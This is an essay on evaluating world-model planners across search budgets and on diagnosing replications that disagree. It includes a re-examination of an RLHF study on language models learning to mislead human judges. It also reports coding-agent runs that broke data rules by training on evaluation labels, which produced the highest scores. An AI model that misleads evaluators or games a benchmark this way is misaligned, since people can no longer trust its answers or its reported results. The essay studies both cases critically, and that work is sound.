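At $s=-1.5$, the planner is at a distance of 15.3 from the goal. The curve first leads away from the goal, so the distance is 18.7 at $s=-0.875$, the farthest point the planner can reach with five actions. Standing still keeps the distance smallest, so a perfect search never moves. A planner that tried one random sequence per decision would pass the goal after about 11 decisions. With a series of nearby targets along the curve, the perfect search reaches the goal in six decisions.

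The experiments fit this account. On Push-T, when the planner aimed directly at the final goal, increasing CEM from 1 round to 30 raised the success rate only from 1.6% to 2.3%. On all four tasks, 2 rounds with either of the nearer targets did better than 30 rounds aimed at the final goal.

### The reversal on Push-T

The two nearer targets, both five steps ahead, are the ones from the Push-T example at the start. The learned target is a network's estimate, and the recorded target is a real frame. Liu and colleagues tested both at five budgets on the same 128 goals per task.

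| CEM rounds | Sequences scored per decision | Push-T, learned | Push-T, recorded | Cube, learned | Cube, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 602 | 25.8% | 8.6% | 40.6% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 1,502 | 44.5% | 43.8% | 52.3% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 3,002 | 48.4% | 69.5% | 59.4% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 9,002 | 52.3% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 46.9% |

The winner changes with the search budget on only one of the four tasks, Push-T. There, the learned target improves early and then levels off, while the recorded target improves slowly at first but eventually scores higher. At 5 rounds, they are one goal apart. The learned target leads at every budget on Cube and TwoRoom, and the recorded target leads at every budget on Reacher, a task with a simulated two-jointed arm.

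The paper reports no paired test, but its success rates put an upper limit on the p-values such a test could give. With 2 rounds, the planner reached 33 goals with the learned target and 11 with the recorded one. The evidence is weakest if it reached no goal with both, which gives a split of 33 to 11 and an exact McNemar p-value of 0.001. With 10 rounds, it reached 62 goals with the learned target and 89 with the recorded one. In the weakest case, it reached 39 goals only with the learned target and 66 only with the recorded one, which gives p = 0.01. The test for a reversal uses the larger of the two one-sided p-values, so its p-value is at most about 0.006.

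That figure does not account for Push-T being chosen from 20 combinations of task and budget. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.11 in the least favourable case, or about 0.01 if success with one target was unrelated to success with the other. A second set of tests also showed the reversal. Liu and colleagues moved the start twice for each goal, each time by executing five preassigned actions. From these new starts, the learned target led by 27.0% to 10.9% with 2 rounds and trailed by 44.5% to 68.0% with 10. The goals were the same, so this is not a fully independent replication, but chance is now an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

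The cause of the reversal is less clear. Accuracy alone does not explain it, because the learned target is closer than the other target to the actual next frame in held-out recordings on all four tasks, including Reacher, where the learned target always loses. The network may be averaging over several plausible next frames. A crude search might approach such an average easily, but the average might be a poor guide to any particular route, so further search would gain little. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

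The results on Cube also depend on how far ahead the recorded target lies. With 30 rounds, using a recorded frame three steps ahead raised success from 46.9% to 61.7%, close to the learned target's 62.5%. The experiments did not include a learned target trained for three steps, so it is unclear whether the learned target would have improved too.

The paper's only hint that search itself can do harm comes from Reacher. When search increased from 10 to 30 rounds, success fell from 85.9% to 75.8% with the recorded target and from 63.3% to 54.7% with the learned one. From the moved starts, however, success with the recorded target rose slightly, from 75.4% to 78.9%, so the decline may be due to chance.

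### What the search leaves for the score to decide

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how well a planner's score picks actions. They tested two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which share an image encoder but predict in different ways. They ran every candidate action sequence from the final round of each search in a resettable simulator and recorded which ones reached the goal. Each task had 144 episodes. The small search scored 320 sequences per plan (5 rounds of 64), and the large search scored 9,000 (30 rounds of 300).

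The table shows results for JEPA-WM. The last two columns give the success rates of the best-scoring final candidate and a randomly chosen one.

| Task and search | Episodes with a successful final candidate | Best-scored candidate | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
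| Push-T, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

On Push-T, the large search helps mainly by finding successful sequences in many more episodes. On PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, the small search already finds a successful sequence in nine out of ten episodes, and the large search helps by filling the final round with better candidates.

After a large search, the best-scored candidate does no better than a random one. To measure how well the score ranks candidates, Zhang and Li use the normalised regret

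$$\frac{\sum_i\big(J_i(\hat c_i)-J_i^*\big)}{\sum_i\big(\bar J_i-J_i^*\big)},$$

where $J$ is the true distance to success, $\hat c_i$ is the best-scored candidate in episode $i$, $J_i^*$ is the lowest true distance among the candidates and $\bar J_i$ is their average. It is 0 for a perfect choice and 1 for a random one. On PointMaze, even with the small search, it rose from 0.39 among the first round's candidates to 0.61 among the last round's, and on Push-T it rose from 0.31 to 0.58. By the last round, the search has discarded the sequences that the score can easily tell are bad. The differences that remain are the ones it measures least well.

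The source of the error depends on the task. When Zhang and Li scored images of the real outcomes instead of predicted ones, regret in the last round fell from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. A better predictor would therefore help on PointMaze, but improving on Push-T would mostly require a better measure of distance.

Despite these errors, the larger search raised success for both models on all three tasks tested at both budgets, with or without replanning. These results show no sign of the collapse in the opening example.

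In one attempt to repair the score, they trained a scorer on PointMaze to estimate how many frames apart two images are. It halved the average regret on fixed sets of candidates, but planning got worse. The original planner succeeded in 33 of 48 episodes, compared with 28 when the new scorer re-ranked the original search's candidates and 21 when it guided the whole search. The search may well have exploited errors in the new scorer. But most of the new scorer's failed plans ended closer to the goal when velocity was counted as well as position, so the search may simply have been optimising a different objective.

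The ranking of the two models also reverses on Push-T when they plan only once. DINO-WM led by 16.7% to 12.5% with the small search, and JEPA-WM led by 67.4% to 61.8% with the large one. These leads are 6 and 8 episodes out of 144. If the two models' outcomes were independent, each lead would have a p-value of about 0.4, so chance is enough to explain the reversal.

### Planning once or replanning

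Zhang and Li also varied how often the planner searches. In one condition, it planned all 30 steps at the start and carried them out. In the other, it replanned from the new image after every five steps, for six searches per episode.

With the same search per plan, replanning beat planning once in all twelve comparisons (two models, three tasks and two budgets). But a planner that replans six times also scores six times as many sequences, so its lead could come from the new images or from the extra search. To separate these, Zhang and Li reran JEPA-WM on Push-T, planning once with 384 candidates per round instead of 64, so that both conditions scored 1,920 sequences per episode.

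| What is equal on Push-T | Plan once | Replan | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 sequences per plan | 12.5% | 36.1% | Replanning, by 23.6 points |
| 1,920 sequences per episode | 48.6% | 36.1% | Planning once, by 12.5 points |
| 9,000 sequences per plan | 67.4% | 68.1% | Replanning, by 0.7 points |

With the total amount of search matched, planning once succeeded in 70 episodes and replanning in 52. Planning once succeeded where replanning failed in 27 episodes, and the reverse happened in 9, which gives p = 0.0039. Planning once also succeeded more often under each of the three seeds.

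The 36.1% in the first two rows comes from the same replanning run, compared with a different run in each row. Both differences are probably real. One comparison tests whether it helps to search again after seeing a new image, and the other tests whether a fixed amount of search works better when done all at once. Someone who wrote only that the methods had "equal compute" could report either one as the winner.

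On PointMaze, the definition of the budget matters less. Replanning succeeded in 89.6% of episodes with 1,920 sequences per episode, while a single plan succeeded in 77.1% with 9,000, so replanning did better with about a fifth of the search. The difference gives p ≈ 0.01 even under the least favourable pairing of the outcomes. New images clearly help there, possibly because PointMaze is the task where the model's predictions cause most of the ranking error, and replanning replaces predictions with observations. On Wall, another two-room navigation task, a single plan with 9,000 sequences did better than replanning with 1,920, but the unequal budgets mean this result doesn't show which planner is better for the same amount of search.

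Replanning more often does not always help, even when the search per plan stays the same. Liu and colleagues took LeWorldModel's standard planner, which executes 25 actions before planning again, and made it replan after every five, which raised the number of predictions per episode about fivefold. Success rose from 17.2% to 27.3% on TwoRoom and from 66.4% to 73.4% on Reacher, but stayed at 7.0% on Push-T and fell from 15.6% to 13.3% on Cube, a difference of three goals.

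Search can be measured by time as well as by the number of sequences scored. A graphics processor can score many candidates in parallel, but each round of CEM has to wait for the previous one. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on Cube, LeWorldModel took 0.86 seconds per episode with 100 candidates per round and 1.04 seconds with 600, only 21% more time for six times as many candidates. These times include running the simulator as well as planning.

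In the matched comparison on Push-T, planning once took 5 rounds of search per episode and replanning took 30. If the comparison had matched time instead of sequences, planning once could probably have searched even more. But planning once does all its searching before the first action. If a robot has a fixed time to choose each action, the relevant budget is the search allowed per decision, and replanning is the better choice on Push-T at 320 sequences.

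### Comparisons in which the order held

Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of search on TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away. Their planner, Dual-WM, uses one search to pick intermediate targets over long spans and a second to find the actions that reach them. They compared it with a version that used only the second search, with LeWorldModel, and with HWM, an earlier two-level planner. They tested each at four search budgets and measured the planning time per environment step.

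Dual-WM succeeded on 90 to 98% of goals. The single-level version rose from 68% at its second-lowest budget to 84% at its highest, and HWM rose from 7% to 33%. LeWorldModel stayed at 40%, although the number of sequences it scored per plan grew from 420 to 6,400. Dual-WM's worst result is better than any other planner's best, so it wins within the tested range however equal budget is defined.

The ranking of two rivals, LeWorldModel and HWM, is less stable. LeWorldModel beat HWM at every budget in this sweep, but in the paper's main comparison, with the same goal distance and step limit, HWM succeeded on 48.3% of goals and LeWorldModel on 27.0%. Each rate comes from 600 episodes, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

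The change may be partly due to the amount of search, since HWM's search for actions scored at most 180 sequences per plan in the sweep and 9,000 in the main comparison. But that does not explain why LeWorldModel lost 13 points at 9,000 sequences when its success did not change between 420 and 6,400. Some other setting probably differed between the two experiments, and the paper gives no explanation.

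Zeng and colleagues compared PhyLatent with LeWorldModel on Cube at three search budgets, using the same 150 goals for both models. The models have the same architecture and planner, but PhyLatent's training adds objectives that make its internal distances reflect physical differences.

| Candidates per round | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent | PhyLatent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 75.3% | 11.3 points |
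| 300 | 70.7% | 82.0% | 11.3 points |
| 600 | 72.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 points |

The lead at 600 candidates is smaller than the others by only five goals, which is not evidence that the models are converging. The 8-point lead is also uncertain by itself, because the paper does not report the discordant counts. The evidence is much stronger at 300 candidates, where PhyLatent led by 81.7% to 69.7% in a separate test on 600 episodes. All of these results come from one checkpoint per method.

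The range of budgets tested can also affect whether a reversal appears. Zeng and colleagues increased the search sixfold, and Liu and colleagues thirtyfold. If Liu and colleagues had started at 10 rounds on Push-T, the recorded target would have won at every budget they tested.

### Token limits and truncated answers

For a language model that reasons in text, the number of tokens it may write plays a similar role to search. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the limit on answer length affected the scores of small reasoning models. A low limit can change a ranking because a model may have too little room to reason well, or because the program may cut it off on its way to a correct answer.

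Suppose that two models attempt 100 problems, and that an unfinished answer counts as wrong.

| Token limit | Model A finishes | A correct | Model B finishes | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95 | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 64 | 98 | 75 |

A leads by 12 problems at the 4,000-token limit and trails by 11 at the higher one. B left 40 answers unfinished at the lower limit, which is more than enough to explain its deficit there. Scoring only the finished answers gives B 83% and A 65%, but this doesn't make the comparison fair, because the problems B finishes quickly are probably the easier ones.

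The experimenter can measure the effect of truncation by generating each answer once with the higher limit and then cutting the saved text at 4,000 tokens. The reasoning is identical up to the cut, so any change in the ranking comes from truncation alone. A model may write more briefly when the prompt states the limit, so this method does not predict its score in that case. If B scores 50 on the cut text but 58 when the prompt states the limit, adapting to the limit recovers 8 of the 25 problems B lost to truncation.

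If users face the same 4,000-token limit, A's lead is real, and B is the worse choice for them no matter how well it would have done with more tokens. But if the limit is a default that nobody checked, the comparison mostly measures how briefly the models write.

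## Finding out why a replication disagrees

When a second laboratory repeats a comparison and gets a different answer, six checks can help find the cause. The table lists them in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

| Check | What it takes | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intervals of the two results | Arithmetic | If the results are compatible, chance is enough to explain the difference |
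| Compare the goals, budgets and success tests | Reading both sets of code | A mismatch means that the studies measured different things |
| Run the original's released weights through the new test code | One set of test episodes | If the published score does not come back, the tests differ. If it does, the cause is probably in the training |
| Look at how episodes fail | Saved logs | The pattern suggests a fault, which a direct measurement can confirm |
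| Repeat with new goals | More test episodes | A lead that disappears depended on the original goals |
| Repeat with new training seeds | New training runs | A lead that disappears belonged to the checkpoints and not to the methods |

### Comparing intervals instead of verdicts

Suppose the first laboratory runs 50 paired goals, of which A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 2. A leads by 16 points (p = 0.039). The second laboratory draws 50 new goals, of which A alone solves 6 and B alone solves 5, a lead of 2 points (p = 1). Only the first result is significant, but chance could easily explain the 14-point difference between the two leads, which has a standard error of 9.3 points and a 95% interval from −4 to 32.

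A prediction interval gives the range in which a new study's estimate should fall. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) recommends it over a confidence interval for forecasting a replication. If both studies measure the same true difference, it is

$$\hat\Delta_1\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2},$$

where $\hat\Delta_1$ is the original lead and the two standard errors belong to the original and the replication. In the example it runs from −2 to 34, and the replication's 2 points fall just inside. A simpler check, which *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) describes, is whether the new estimate lies within the original's confidence interval. Here that interval runs from 3 to 29, so the replication would fail. The simpler check ignores the replication's own noise, and two equally large studies of the same true difference fail it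 about 17% of the time.

If the second laboratory also trains new checkpoints, the formula must include the variation between training runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points in each study's difference, the prediction interval widens to between −7 and 39. Almost any replication would fall inside that interval, so a result that does is only weak support for the original claim. Simonsohn's small-telescopes test is more useful here because it checks whether the original study was large enough to be informative.

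*A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015) applies prediction intervals to 92 replications in psychology. Seventy replication estimates fell inside the interval from the original study, and two fell above it. Most replications were compatible with their originals, partly because small original studies gave wide intervals. But 20 estimates fell below the interval, and chance alone would put about two there, so chance does not explain all of the disagreements.

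Few replicators seem to make this comparison. Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi (2026), in *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering*, reviewed ten replications from 2021 to 2025 and found none that compared confidence intervals or used prediction intervals. In four, the basis for the verdict was missing or unclear. They advise replicators to state in advance how close the two effects must be.

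### Matching the goals, the budget and the success test

If the intervals are clearly incompatible, the next step is to compare what the two laboratories ran. Tests with the same name can differ greatly. When Singh replaced goals 25 frames ahead with each recorded run's own target, the released weights' success rate on TwoRoom fell from 84% to 8%. The second test allowed three times as many steps, but its goals were on average about 136 units away at the start, compared with 46 in the first.

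Singh spent a day ruling out five explanations for the low scores on distant goals, including the step limit and the number of search rounds. Singh then queried the episode lengths, which took a minute, and found that those goals all came from runs that had timed out. It makes sense to look at the test data before experimenting with the model.

This comparison needs the original source code as well as the configuration files. Singh compared 40 elements of the training and test pipeline with that code, and 24 matched exactly. None of the four most important mismatches appeared in a configuration file. In the worst, Singh's data loader kept only one action in five, so the movements implied by the actions it supplied were wrong by a median of 25.6 units, although the agent typically moved only 13.3. Two earlier audits against the configuration files had found no problem. In TwoRoom, an agent's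 movement equals its speed times the sum of its actions, so a one-line test of this identity would have caught the error.

The images have to match too. For three training runs, Singh tested planners in a 32-pixel imitation of TwoRoom that looked almost identical to the real environment, and every planner did worse than random actions. The encoder's codes for these images were typically 61 units from the code of the nearest real frame, whereas the codes of real frames were about 2.4 units from their nearest neighbours. Singh's test program now measures this distance first and reports no success rate if it is too large.

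A baseline can also change while keeping its name. *LeWorldModel* (2026) usually leaves out the body-position inputs that DINO-WM, a rival model, originally used, to make the comparison fairer. Its DINO-WM scores may therefore differ from those in the DINO-WM paper.

Even within one study, runs may not use the settings they are labeled with. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) compared a new method, SAN, with truncated importance sampling (TIS), a standard correction for training a language model on text written by an older copy of itself. SAN and its two variants led TIS by about 2.5 points on average. But the launch script had overwritten the data seed for TIS, so the three TIS runs labeled as different seeds all used the same order of training data. Once Pan restored the seeds, the lead fell to 0.9 points.

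In a second training program, Pan found that a queue had supplied the same first batch for 33 consecutive updates. TIS fell to zero reward with that queue and reached 0.70 without it. SAN did about equally well either way. It still led by 7 to 10 points on held-out problems after the repair, so the fault explained TIS's collapse but not all of SAN's advantage. Pan recommends printing the full settings of every run and comparing the first batches each received.

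Asking the original researchers takes little effort, though they may not reply. Singh sent four questions to LeWorldModel's corresponding author and had received no reply by the time of submission. The released files answered three of them. For example, LeWorldModel's appendix gives a history length of one frame, but the shape of the released weights shows that the model takes three.

### Released weights and patterns of failure

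Running released weights through the new test code separates faults in testing from faults in training. Singh measured 84% with LeWorldModel's weights, and the published figure is about 87%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.53). With only 50 episodes, this check can miss a fault that lowers the score by ten points, but it finds large ones.

It found one on the first attempt, when the same weights scored 46%. The images had passed their check, and the random-action control had reproduced its earlier result exactly. But 22 of the 27 unsuccessful episodes ended farther from the goal than they began, and the successful ones took a median of 5 steps, compared with 21 for Singh's own checkpoint. A planner behaves this way if its model underestimates how far each action moves the agent. Singh measured the scale of the actions directly, found it was wrong, and got 84% after correcting it.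 Without examining the failures, Singh might have reported that the released weights fell 41 points short of their published score.

Overshooting alone was not enough to identify the fault, because the retrained checkpoint, whose action scale was correct, also moved away from distant goals in 26 of its 37 failures with the 150-step limit. Singh traced that problem to the planner's distance score. A pattern of failures can therefore suggest what to measure, but the measurement has to confirm the cause.

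Tiny changes to a checkpoint can also alter its results. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal numbers using averages that the training program stores with the weights. Singh recomputed these averages for a checkpoint that was already well calibrated, leaving the weights unchanged. The prediction error moved by less than 2%, but 7 of 50 planning episodes changed outcome. Singh's tests otherwise repeat exactly, so the new averages caused all seven changes. If such changes help or hurt at random, seven of them typically shift the success rate by about 5 points. Two laboratories should therefore confirm that they have the same file before they try to explain a gap of that size.

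### The re-examination of an RLHF study

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the evidence in a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, and traced part of it to the experimental set-up.

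The replicators first reran the original code on two-choice questions about long stories. They reproduced the main simulated result, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models chose a single letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The released checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

This led them to check the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the model. GPT-4o classified roughly 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it against the text.

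Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out the text that had originally been missing.

| Set-up | Accuracy during RLHF | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
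| Original | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Full story, new model and prompts | 49% to 72% | No |
| Missing text, new model and prompts | Little better than chance | No |

The effect on accuracy reversed direction, and the last two rows indicate that access to the story made a large difference. But Chandna and colleagues go too far in attributing the original pattern entirely to the missing text. The text is also missing in the third row, yet the pattern does not appear there, so the new model or the new prompts must also have mattered. They did not test those two changes separately.

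They repeated only one setting, the story questions with a general-purpose reward model. They did not retrain with the other reward model or repeat the study with human evaluators. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not retrain with this fixed. The evidence against the original claim is therefore strong for one experiment and indirect for the rest.

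The original authors replied in the LessWrong version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They stand by their claim that the experiment illustrates unintended deception, arguing that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a human judge with no time to read a long document, and that truncation is common in popular training software. Studying such a judge is reasonable, but that does not explain why the model answering the questions should lose most of the story too. A reader objected in a comment that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice, and that papers citing it had understood it that way.

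In the reply, the disagreement is about what the experiment represents, not about the new accuracy figures. Both results may be correct for their own set-ups. The original shows what can happen when neither model has the evidence, which is a narrower finding than one about RLHF in general.

### How much identical runs differ

Some disagreements remain after the settings match. Before looking for a deeper cause, it helps to know how much identical runs differ. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this for coding agents, which combine a language model with a program that gives it tools. Each agent had to improve the code that trains a model to predict late flights. The score was the chance that the resulting model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw.

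One study ran six pairings of agent and language model 52 times each. Among runs that followed the rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the six pairings' averages spanned only 0.0095. In comparisons of two agents on the same language model, averaging three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws, so two teams with three runs each could easily report opposite winners. The study estimated that detecting even the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

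The scoring contributed almost none of this variation. In spot checks, retraining from an agent's delivered code reproduced its score to within about 0.0002. The differences therefore came from what the agents did in each run, though unrecorded changes in the hosted language models may have contributed.

The highest-scoring runs need as much inspection as the failed ones. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, either by training on labelled evaluation data or by using information from the whole batch of flights being scored. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but left the spread between the averages almost unchanged. A replication that included one of these runs could report a large gain that nobody else could reproduce within the rules.

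When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also scored the delivered programs on flights from the following year, the average gain over the starting code fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Their main findings were smaller but in the same direction, and the pairings still differed from each other less than identical runs did. "New goals" can therefore mean two tests. Fresh goals from the same population show whether the first draw was lucky, while goals from a new population show whether the result holds elsewhere. A smaller lead in the second test does not mean the first study was wrong.

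### Singh's pre-registered experiment

A 39-point gap between same-room and cross-wall goals disappeared in Singh's comparison, which shows how a correction to the test and a new checkpoint can each change a result. Critics of latent world models had predicted that planners would struggle with goals they can reach only by first moving away from them. TwoRoom tests this prediction because reaching a goal in the other room requires a detour through the door.

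Each of the 110 pairs matched a same-room goal with one across the wall, and the median difference in distance within a pair was 0.02 units. A program that knew the true positions and steered through the door reached all 220 goals within the step limit. Singh fixed the episodes and the decision rules in advance. The design had 82% power to detect a 20-point difference.

| Test | Same room | Across the wall | Difference (95% interval) | p-value | Overall success |
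|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, as registered | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 (27.2 to 51.0) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 59.5% |
| Same checkpoint, action scale corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 (0.5 to 24.9) | 0.054 | 68.2% |
| Retrained checkpoint | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 (−16.4 to 3.7) | 0.248 | 17.7% |

The first correction changed only how the test program passed actions to the model. The weights and goals stayed the same, so about two-thirds of the original gap came from a measurement error. The tiny first p-value could not rule out such an error, because it reflects chance in the sample of goals and would be just as small if the test program had a consistent fault.

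The third result's interval ends at +3.7, which rules out the 20-point effect that the study was designed to detect. The interval also includes zero, so the result does not establish a reversal. The p-value implies that the planner reached only the cross-wall goal in 17 pairs and only the same-room goal in 10. The printed intervals ignore the matching, but an interval that accounts for it runs from −15.5 to +2.8 and supports the same conclusions.

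Low overall success makes the third result harder to interpret. At 17.7% overall success, the gap could be at most about 35 points, even if every success were in one group, so this checkpoint could not have shown a 39-point gap regardless of the wall's effect. Comparing proportions is fairer. In the first test, the planner reached cross-wall goals about half as often as same-room goals. The same ratio at 17.7% overall success would give a gap of about 12 points, which the interval also excludes.

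The wall might still matter to a better planner. The retrained checkpoint often overshot far goals, and those failures could hide any difficulty the wall adds. Repeating the 220 episodes with the step estimator from Singh's follow-up would be a better test, because the planner reaches most far goals with it.

The third test also does not show what a new training seed alone would do. The two checkpoints differ in learning rate, history length and several other training settings as well as seed, and Singh trained only one copy of each. Separating the effect of the seed from that of the settings would require training several seeds under each recipe.

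A related measurement changed in the same way. On a checkpoint from before the corrections, Singh found that the codes for positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart as those for positions in the same room at equal physical distance, which suggested that the model's distances took account of the wall. In the follow-up, Singh found no sign of this, as the planner's distance score was about 4% *lower* across the wall.

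The follow-up also contains a possible reversal between checkpoints, with a partial explanation. Singh compared the step estimator with a score based on the agent's estimated position, using goals 100 frames away and allowing 150 steps. On the retrained checkpoint, the step estimator reached 98% of goals and the position score reached 88%. On the released weights, the step estimator reached 34% and the position score reached 70%.

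The released model's predictions are less accurate, and a step estimator trained only on real frames had 74% more error on that model's predicted frames, compared with 3% more on the retrained checkpoint's. Singh then also trained the estimator on predicted frames, which cut the increase on the released weights from 74% to 11%. The 34% comes from this improved estimator, so the mismatch explains only part of the deficit. The reversal is also uncertain. With 50 episodes, the step estimate's 10-point lead on the retrained checkpoint has a one-sided p-value between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on how the outcomes overlapped.

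## Designing and reporting a comparison across budgets

Singh's last comparison could not settle which of two scores guides a planner better, because it used 50 episodes and one checkpoint of each model. Experimenters who suspect that the winner changes with the budget can plan the study around that possibility. For example, they could test whether planner B overtakes planner A when both search more, and whether that depends on how far away the goals are.

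### A design with 8,000 episodes

The experimenter trains both methods with the same five seeds, which takes ten training runs. Both methods then search with four budgets: 300, 900, 2,700 and 8,100 action sequences per decision, or 1, 3, 9 and 27 rounds of CEM. For each seed, the experimenter draws 100 near goals and 100 far ones, and both methods attempt all of them at every budget. The total is

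$$2\ \text{methods}\times4\ \text{budgets}\times2\ \text{levels}\times100\ \text{goals}\times5\ \text{seeds}=8{,}000\ \text{episodes}.$$

Four budgets, each triple the one before, cover a 27-fold range, while four budgets in equal steps of 300 (300, 600, 900 and 1,200) cover only a fourfold range and could easily miss a reversal.

Each slice contains 500 pairs of episodes. If the true lead varies between seeds by 5 points and the systems disagree on a fifth of the goals, as in the earlier examples, A's lead in one slice has a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The test then has 80% power only for leads of about 11 points or more. Eight thousand episodes are therefore enough to detect a reversal as large as the one on Push-T, but not to confirm gains of 2 or 3 points.

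If the experimenter can't afford the full design, each possible cut gives up a different claim.

| Cut | Episodes left | What the study can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the two middle budgets | 4,000 | Roughly where B overtakes A |
| Halve the goals | 4,000 | Leads of about 11 to 13 points in one slice |
| Drop one difficulty level | 4,000 | Whether the answer depends on difficulty |
| Drop the largest budget | 6,000 | Which method wins with a large search |
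| Keep one seed per method | 1,600 | Anything about the methods rather than two checkpoints |

If only a quarter of the episodes can be run, the best plan is to drop the middle budgets first and then halve the number of goals. The remaining 2,000 episodes can still reveal a large reversal at either difficulty level, but they require 35% of the original search computation because the largest budget accounts for two-thirds of all the sequences scored. If computing time is the constraint, the experimenter has to reduce the number of goals further, to about 35 per level for each seed.

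The seeds should be the last thing to go, although cutting them saves the most.

### Budget units and equal tuning

The number of sequences scored is a convenient unit because it does not depend on the computer, but it can be a poor guide to time. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the search of a planner called PRISM on Cube from 9,000 sequences per decision to 600, a fifteenth as many. The time per episode fell only to about a third, from 34.3 to 10.9 seconds.

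Someone waiting for a robot to move cares about wall-clock time, but that time also depends on how well each method is programmed. Another planner in the same study re-encoded the current image and the goal in each of its 30 rounds. Storing the encodings cut planning time from 11.5 to 4.7 seconds without changing the chosen actions. If only one method's program had this improvement, a comparison at equal time would favour that method for a reason unrelated to how well it plans.

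Counting arithmetic operations (the multiplications and additions a method performs) suits comparisons between models of different sizes because the count is the same on every machine. However, the count leaves out the time spent waiting between rounds of CEM. Environment steps are the natural unit when acting is slow or wears out a robot. In the design above, every slice needs the same step limit, because a limit that varied between slices would act as a second budget.

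The experimenter should hold the budget equal in the unit that limits the eventual user and record the other units. Spacing the budgets by a constant factor helps readers compare the systems in those other units. For example, if the budgets are spaced by a factor of three and B takes three times as long as A to score a sequence, a reader can approximate equal time by comparing A at 2,700 sequences with B at 900.

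Both methods should also get the same number of tuning trials, say 20 random settings each, scored on goals and seeds that the final test does not use. Settings tuned with 300 sequences may work badly with 8,100, so the experimenter should tune both methods either at the same budget or at every budget. If A is tuned at the small budget and B at the large one, the tuning alone could produce a reversal.

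### Stopping early without inflating false positives

Testing repeatedly as results arrive, and stopping as soon as one test is significant, raises the false-positive rate. If two systems are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. But the measured difference fluctuates as results arrive, and it only has to cross the cut-off at one test to produce a false positive. An experimenter who plans 100 goals and tests after every ten therefore has a false-positive rate of about 19%. With five equally spaced tests the rate is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%.

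Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed the problem in simulations by running a standard fixed-sample test after every trial. They then built STEP, a test that allows evaluators to check the results after every trial.

1. The experimenter chooses a maximum number of trials per system and an overall false-positive rate, for example 50 trials and 5%.
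2. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the trials, so that 1% is available by trial 10 and 2% by trial 20.
3. For each trial number, a program works out in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the total chance of a false alarm so far within the allowance, whatever success rate the two systems share.
4. The experimenter runs the trials and stops when the counts reach one of those pairs. If they never do, the comparison ends undecided.

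In one experiment, a robot folded a towel in 56% of 50 trials with an early checkpoint and 92% with a later one. STEP would have stopped the comparison after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials, it would have stopped after 23, so a generous maximum adds few trials when the gap is large.

On three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per system in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for the fixed plan. Snyder and colleagues ran each task's test at the 1% level and reported an overall false-positive rate of 3% for the claim that one system was better on all three tasks. The 3% figure is more conservative than necessary, because the claim requires all three tests to succeed and so its false-positive rate is already at most 1%.

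Early stopping can't make up for too few trials. In tests of a robot placing a carrot on a plate, 100 trials per system weren't enough to establish which system was better, despite gaps of 8 and 9 points. If the true gaps were that large, even a nearly optimal test would need about 500 trials for 80% power.

STEP counts each system's successes separately, so it does not benefit from shared goals. A later method, N-SCORE, uses the difference on each pair of trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence value of $X_0=1$ and update it after each pair:

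$$X_{n+1}=\big(1+\xi\,(r_A-r_B)\big)\,X_n .$$

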